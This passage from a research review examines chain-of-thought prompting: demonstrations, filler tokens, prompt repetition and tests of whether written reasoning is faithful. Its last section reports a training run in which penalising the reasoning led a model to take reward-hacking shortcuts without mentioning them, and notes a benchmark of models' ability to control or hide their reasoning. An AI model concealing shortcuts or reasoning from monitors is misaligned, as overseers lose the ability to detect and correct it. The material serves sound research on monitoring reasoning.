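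Overall, this favours useful content over length, though long demonstrations may still cue the model to work carefully. Jin and colleagues' gains on GSM8K were 5 to 13 points, larger than Wang and Reid's. Part of the difference could come from GPT-3.5 writing a better chain of its own, but the models and methods differ too much to say how much.

### Why longer chains often look less accurate

A model's longer answers are often its worse ones, which is odd if more reasoning helps. For one Qwen3-4B model, Wang and Reid found a correlation of −0.252 between length and accuracy. When they compared only answers with the same plan, the negative association fell to about zero. Their explanation is that a model writes more when an attempt is going badly, so the length results from the difficulty.

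Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten answers per question from two small reasoning models and ranked them by length. For one model, accuracy peaked at the fourth-shortest answer on GSM8K and the second-shortest on the harder MATH dataset, then declined. For the other, the shortest answer was the most accurate on MATH. They capped answers at about 8,000 tokens, so some of the longest may have been wrong because they were cut off.

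In *Don't Overthink it* (2025), Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues drew 20 reasoning chains per question from a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model and excluded unfinished answers. On three maths competitions, the shortest chains were right 63.4% of the time and the longest 28.9%. Harder questions still needed longer chains on average.

Comparing answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but one attempt can still go worse than another. *Re²* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how this happens by cutting off wrong answers partway and having the model continue from there. For most of them, the chance of success had already dropped substantially after the first 20% of the text. The long answers typically contained an early mistake, such as a wrong approach, from which the model rarely recovered, so much of their length came after the mistake.

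Length itself may also do some harm. *When More Is Less* attributes the eventual decline to errors, because each added step is another chance to make one, and derives a best number of steps that depends on the model's ability and the task's difficulty. Wang and Reid's comparison doesn't refute this. They required the same plan, which excluded answers that were long because the model changed its approach, and extra steps may do the most harm in those answers.

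### Filler tokens and repeated questions

A more direct way to test whether extra computation helps is to replace the written reasoning with filler tokens, such as dots or counting, before the answer. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, neither Claude 2 nor GPT-3.5 did better with filler on common question-answering and maths tests. This weakens the idea that length alone explains the results of Jin and colleagues, since most of them came from a version of GPT-3.5.

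Some newer models do benefit from filler text. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 fairly easy competition problems and made it answer immediately. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 51.0% when the prompt counted from 1 to 300 after the problem, and to 51.2% when it stated the problem five times. Placeholder Latin worked as well as counting. GPT-3.5 again gained nothing, and neither GPT-4.1 nor GPT-5.1 gained measurably from filler.

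Greenblatt also checked whether the prompt had just encouraged the model to try harder. When the prompt said it included filler tokens to give the model "extra space to process the problem" but didn't include them, accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as without that explanation. With the filler but no explanation, accuracy was 50.4%, so the improvement for this model came from the tokens rather than the encouragement.

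Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same problems when it could use up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning. Filler improved accuracy by about an eighth as much, though with far fewer tokens.

Repeating the question seems to help for a different reason. A language model processes text from left to right, so it processes the start of a prompt without information from the end. In a second copy, every word comes after the whole question. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, found that repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worsened them in none. Padding the prompt with dots to the same length gave no improvement. When they asked the models to think step by step, repetition helped in only five of 28 tests and hurt in one, probably because models often restate the question when they reason.

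The effect of filler text does not vary consistently with model strength. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions from adding characters such as spaces, line breaks and dots, and the smaller models gained most.

Results from 2026 are also mixed. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, using counting from 1 to 100 as the extra text. The median change was 0.6 points on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, although Opus 4.5 gained 11.2. On four-digit multiplication, the median change was 3.1 points. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, lost 0.6 points on the arithmetic and gained 3.1 on multiplication.

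Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, got much larger gains from the same model. Their problems were small systems of equations that give the value of one variable, define a second in terms of it, and require a number based on the second. With its reasoning switched off, Kimi K2.5 got 28.7% right. This rose to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots before answering and to 45.8% when it counted to 25. The filler scores come only from the 71% of attempts in which the model wrote the filler as instructed. But the gain was about as large when Brauer and colleagues inserted the filler themselves, so selection can't explain it.

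The task seems to matter more than the model here. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with inserted filler. The nested-arithmetic results for Kimi K2.5 come from Baherwani and colleagues, those for DeepSeek V3 come from Greenblatt, and the rest come from Brauer and colleagues.

| Task | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek V3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems of equations | 31 → 46 | 31 → 61 |
| Adding two recalled facts | 39 → 48 | 21 → 24 |
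| Nested arithmetic | 23 → 23 | 17 → 18 |

Both models gained most on the equations and almost nothing on nested arithmetic, possibly because filler adds parallel work but no sequential steps. The equations need only a few steps, which may fit within the model's layers, while the nested expressions need more. That can't be a fixed limit, because Opus 4.5 gained about as much on nested arithmetic in both studies that tested it.

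The prompts also differed in their number of examples. Brauer and colleagues included five, while the other two studies included ten. The number of examples can change which fillers help. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, Baherwani and colleagues found that the fillers that did the most harm without examples helped the most with five or ten. Placement also matters, since Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler placed before the question.

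Not every gain from filler comes from extra work on the problem. In one multiplication test, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from reading anything earlier in the prompt, including the question, and the gain remained. Filler can apparently also help by changing how the model handles the prompt.

### Demonstrations in reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains without demonstrations, so a long example helps them less. DeepSeek evaluates its R1 model without demonstrations because they may lower its accuracy, and OpenAI advises against chain-of-thought prompts for its reasoning models.

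Low-quality examples might have been the cause, since many of the standard ones were written for weaker models. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Harm to Help* by using R1's own long solutions to problems similar to the test question as examples. Accuracy fell for all five reasoning models they tested. On the 2025 AIME competition, one example lowered it by roughly 6 to 16% and three by up to 35%. The models sometimes copied the example's steps as if the new problem were the same one. In other cases they failed to apply a method that the example had shown.

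Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion. They found that chain-of-thought prompting, with or without demonstrations, improved reasoning models' accuracy in 72% of cases. On the 2024 AIME, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 10.0% without demonstrations, 56.7% with one and 43.3% with five.

Ge and colleagues compared their demonstrations with a weak baseline. Hassid and colleagues measured the same model at 71.8% on the same competition without demonstrations. Ge and colleagues used a bare question-and-answer format and always took the model's most likely next token, and the model often wrote very little or got stuck repeating doubts about its own work hundreds of times. Five demonstrations cut these doubts from an average of 414 per problem to fewer than three. The demonstrations probably compensated for a poor set-up more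 than they improved the model's reasoning.

The study by Ge and colleagues is still useful evidence that demonstrations set the length and style of what a model writes. When the prompt contained five short examples, many of the correct answers on another maths dataset had only about 100 tokens of reasoning. Jin and colleagues' long demonstrations may similarly have led GPT-3.5 to write longer reasoning.

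Demonstrations can still help current models a lot when the examples contain information the model lacks. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) has models track positions on a graph whose points are fruit names. With reasoning off or set to low, GPT-6.1-Terra and two other recent models improved substantially as the number of examples rose from none to 32, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80%.

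## What the results say about the faithfulness of written reasoning

A generated chain is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer, which is a different property from correctness. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a chain that is wrong but probably faithful. In a made-up population, 30% of people own a TV, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model has to find the percentage of the whole population that owns at least four, which is 7.2%. In the chain, it misstates the 24% as 20%, calculates that 20% of 30% is 6%, and chooses 4.67% because 6% is not among the options. The mistake in the chain explains why the model missed the right answer.

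A chain can also be correct but unfaithful. A large model may compute 264 + 964 immediately and still write out several correct steps that justify the answer but played no part in producing it.

### From wrong examples to unfaithful chains

The experiments with incorrect rationales suggest a tempting argument against trusting written reasoning:

1. Wrong rationales in a prompt still improve accuracy.
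2. So the content of reasoning doesn't matter.
3. So a generated chain doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

The first claim is true of many experiments, but not of those where the demonstrations had to teach an unfamiliar method, such as addition in base 9. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a rationale's content includes more than its correctness. For example, text-davinci-002 performed worse with rationales about the wrong topic than with no rationales at all.

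The third claim wouldn't follow even if the second were true of demonstrations, because the third is about the chains that the models generated, and the errors were in the demonstrations. A model could learn from the demonstrations only to write out its working, and still depend on every line of that working.

Jin and colleagues measured only accuracy, not faithfulness. To compute it, they kept only the first part of each response that fitted the answer format, so a correct answer counted the same whether the reasoning before it was sound, flawed or unused by the model. They don't conclude that written reasoning is unfaithful, and in their introduction they credit chain-of-thought prompting with "crucial interpretability".

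Wang and colleagues read the chains that text-davinci-002 wrote after seeing invalid demonstrations. Nearly all the chains with correct answers used valid steps. Overall, the model's chains included 39.8% of the intermediate numbers in the reference solutions, almost as many as after valid demonstrations (43.9%). The newer text-davinci-003 included slightly more of them after invalid demonstrations than after valid ones.

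The model also made similar mistakes after valid and invalid demonstrations. Wang and colleagues examined 20 questions that the model got wrong only after invalid demonstrations and 20 that it got wrong only after valid ones. Calculation errors made up 20% of each group. Missing steps made up 35% of the first group and 25% of the second, a difference of only two questions, and misunderstandings made up the rest.

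The invalid logic in the demonstrations mostly did not carry over into the generated chains, but other flaws did. After irrelevant demonstrations, 15 of the 20 chains that Wang and colleagues checked were irrelevant to the question, and many were about stock subjects such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses. After demonstrations with shuffled wording, 14 of 20 chains had incoherent wording. Accuracy fell sharply in both cases, which is some evidence that the answers depended on the chains.

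A valid chain of reasoning can still be unfaithful. But text-davinci-002 did far worse on these questions when its demonstrations contained no reasoning, so many of its correct answers presumably depended on the reasoning it wrote.

There is still one reason to doubt that written reasoning is faithful. The model ignored part of its prompt, so the prompt is a poor guide to what the model is doing. Someone who read the invalid demonstrations would have expected nonsense, but the model produced sensible arithmetic. Wang and colleagues point out that the model would have failed if the task had been to produce invalid reasoning. They worry that models may rely too much on what they already know and overlook important information in the prompt. A model's own chain of thought is also part of its input when it answers, so it could overlook that too.

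Demonstrations can also influence an answer without leaving any sign in the chain. Lanham and colleagues describe an earlier study by Turpin and colleagues in which the demonstrations biased a model towards a particular answer. The model's chains gave other explanations for its answers and did not mention the demonstrations.

### A chain about the wrong people

Jin and colleagues print one response that looks like a striking case of unfaithful reasoning. The response illustrates their "repeat the state" strategy on a coin question about Jeff, Jen, Giselle and Noel, in which Jen and Giselle flip the coin. But it describes Rachel, Alisa, Fanny and Jeffery, none of whom flips the coin, and concludes that the coin is still heads up, which happens to be the correct answer to the original question.

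If the model really wrote this, it ignored the question and got a yes-or-no answer right by luck. A copying error in the paper seems more likely, so the example proves nothing on its own. The response would fit another question in the dataset, about four people who all leave the coin alone. The names in the response don't come from the demonstration, which is about Janette, Stacey, Ronny and Kim. The paper's two versions of the taxi demonstration contain a similar slip.

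Even if a model actually produced a response like this, the reasoning could still be faithful. The conclusion follows from the steps, since a coin that nobody flips stays heads up. The chain would misdescribe the question but could accurately record how the model reached "yes". One test would be to edit the chain so that Rachel flips the coin, then see whether the answer changes to "no".

### Changing the model's own chain

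Lanham and colleagues built their tests on this idea. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a 175-billion-parameter model trained as an assistant. For each question they collected 100 chains, most three to six sentences long, and interfered with them in several ways.

In one test they cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer straight away. If the model already gives its final answer at that point, the rest of the chain can't have decided it. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring what it wrote. (The chain about TVs came from this test.)

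They summarised each test as a score that would be 0 if the answer never changed. Higher scores mean the answer depended more on the chain.

| Questions | Accuracy without → with chain (%) | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 → 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 → 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 68 → 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
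| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 → 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 → 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 → 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88 → 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 → 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, the only one of these sets that Jin and colleagues also used, and less than 10% of the time on the three science sets. How much the answer depended on the chain had little to do with whether the chain improved accuracy. LogiQA had the second-highest scores for dependence on the chain, although the chain raised accuracy there by only one point, and on HellaSwag the chain lowered accuracy.

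A third test checked whether the chains carried hidden information in their exact wording. Another model paraphrased them without seeing the question, and accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks. Replacing the chain with dots didn't improve accuracy, so the model apparently wasn't using the extra text to do helpful reasoning it didn't write down.

Larger models depended less on their chains of thought. A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight sets. On addition problems, dependence fell as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model depends less on its chain when it can already answer the question.

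Accuracy in the 2024 study varied in a similar way. Without an instruction to think step by step, GPT-3.5 scored 40.0% on MultiArith and 82.7% on SingleEq. Adding the instruction raised these scores by 51.5 and 4.7 points, respectively. The written steps must have mattered for about half of the MultiArith questions, but the model could answer most SingleEq questions without them. It would therefore make little sense to call GPT-3.5's chains faithful or unfaithful overall, even within that one study.

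These tests measure whether the answer depends on the chain, which is not quite the same as whether the chain is faithful. A chain may describe the reasoning accurately even if the model gives the same answer without it. If the answer changes, the chain mattered, but it may have left something out. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent view of the model's internal reasoning to check the chains against, and they present each test as a way of ruling out one kind of failure.

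In another common test, researchers add a hint to the question and look for chains that don't mention the hint even though it affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such chains can still be faithful. In one experiment, the researchers replaced each chain that had failed the hint test with three dots, and counted the chain as faithful if the answer changed. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the hint test checks whether a chain is complete, while the dots test checks whether the answer depends on it.

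### Copying the last line

Tests that insert mistakes have another weakness. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, traced it to the last line of maths solutions, which usually states the answer. A model can copy that answer without using the reasoning above it.

Garcia gave models ready-made solutions to GSM8K problems with errors in different places. Errors in the first or middle third had no effect on Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, while errors in the final third lowered its accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia first removed the sentence that states the answer, errors in the final third lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the larger drop may not mean that the important reasoning happens near the end.

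Garcia then varied the reasoning and the last line separately. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reasoning | Last line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Correct | 95 | 98.7 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 4.7 |

Wrong reasoning made almost no difference when the last line was correct. The models weren't ignoring the reasoning completely, though, because correct reasoning still led to the right answer more than 30% of the time when the last line was wrong. The small Qwen model was about as likely to follow a wrong last line when it had written the solution itself (69%) as when it hadn't (63%).

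Some larger models follow the wrong last line much less often. On the same version of the test, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 59% of the time and Qwen 2.5-32B only 1%. Garcia's figure of 100% for the 7B model comes from a version with a more forceful wrong ending. Greater size doesn't guarantee a low rate, though, since the newer Qwen3-14B still followed the wrong line 48% of the time.

In the 2023 study, the model almost always stated its choice near the end of the chain, so cutting off the end also removed the stated answer. Part of AQuA's high score may reflect the loss of that answer. The low scores on science questions are more reliable because the model usually gave the same answer with no chain. Wang and Reid masked the numbers in their rewritten reasoning partly to prevent the model from copying a stated answer.

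Garcia also stopped Qwen 2.5-3B while it was writing its own solutions and asked for the answer. The model was right 2% of the time after the first step, 27% after the third and 56% after the full solution. Of the problems it eventually got right, it could answer fewer than 4% after one step, so on these problems it was not choosing an answer at the start and then inventing a justification. Evidently, a model can need its steps when it writes a solution and still copy the last line when it reads a finished one.

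### What reasoning models leave unsaid

Even when an answer depends on the chain, the chain can omit something important. This matters most for reasoning models, because developers read their chains for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the features of shortcuts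 became 26% more common in the solutions.

The penalty had therefore taught the model to mention shortcuts less often without reducing how many it took. If the features in the solutions fairly measure how many it took, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run without the reasoning in view, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

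The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the percentages are weak evidence about Gemini 4 Argon. They also don't show that the chains had become useless, since nearly two-thirds of the model's shortcuts still appeared in them at the end. But even at the start, someone relying on the chains alone would have missed about one in nine shortcuts.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark for this ability. A high score suggests that a model could hide things if it had a reason to, but doesn't mean that it does.

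A chain may also continue after the model has settled on an answer. Baherwani and colleagues cite 2026 work by Boppana and colleagues, who could read a model's final answer from its internal activity long before the answer became apparent in the chain. Their finding differs from Garcia's, but Garcia asked small models to state an answer early, and a model's internal activity may reveal an answer before the model can state it. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that leading models already do some consequential computation that leaves no readable trace in their output.

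Written reasoning may still be more informative on some tasks than on others. Korbak and colleagues argue that complex problems often require a model to write out its reasoning, even if simple ones don't. The 2023 results on addition fit this view, because the models depended more on their chains when the sums were harder. Shortcuts complicate this view, because they can make a hard task easy enough that the model doesn't need to write much down.
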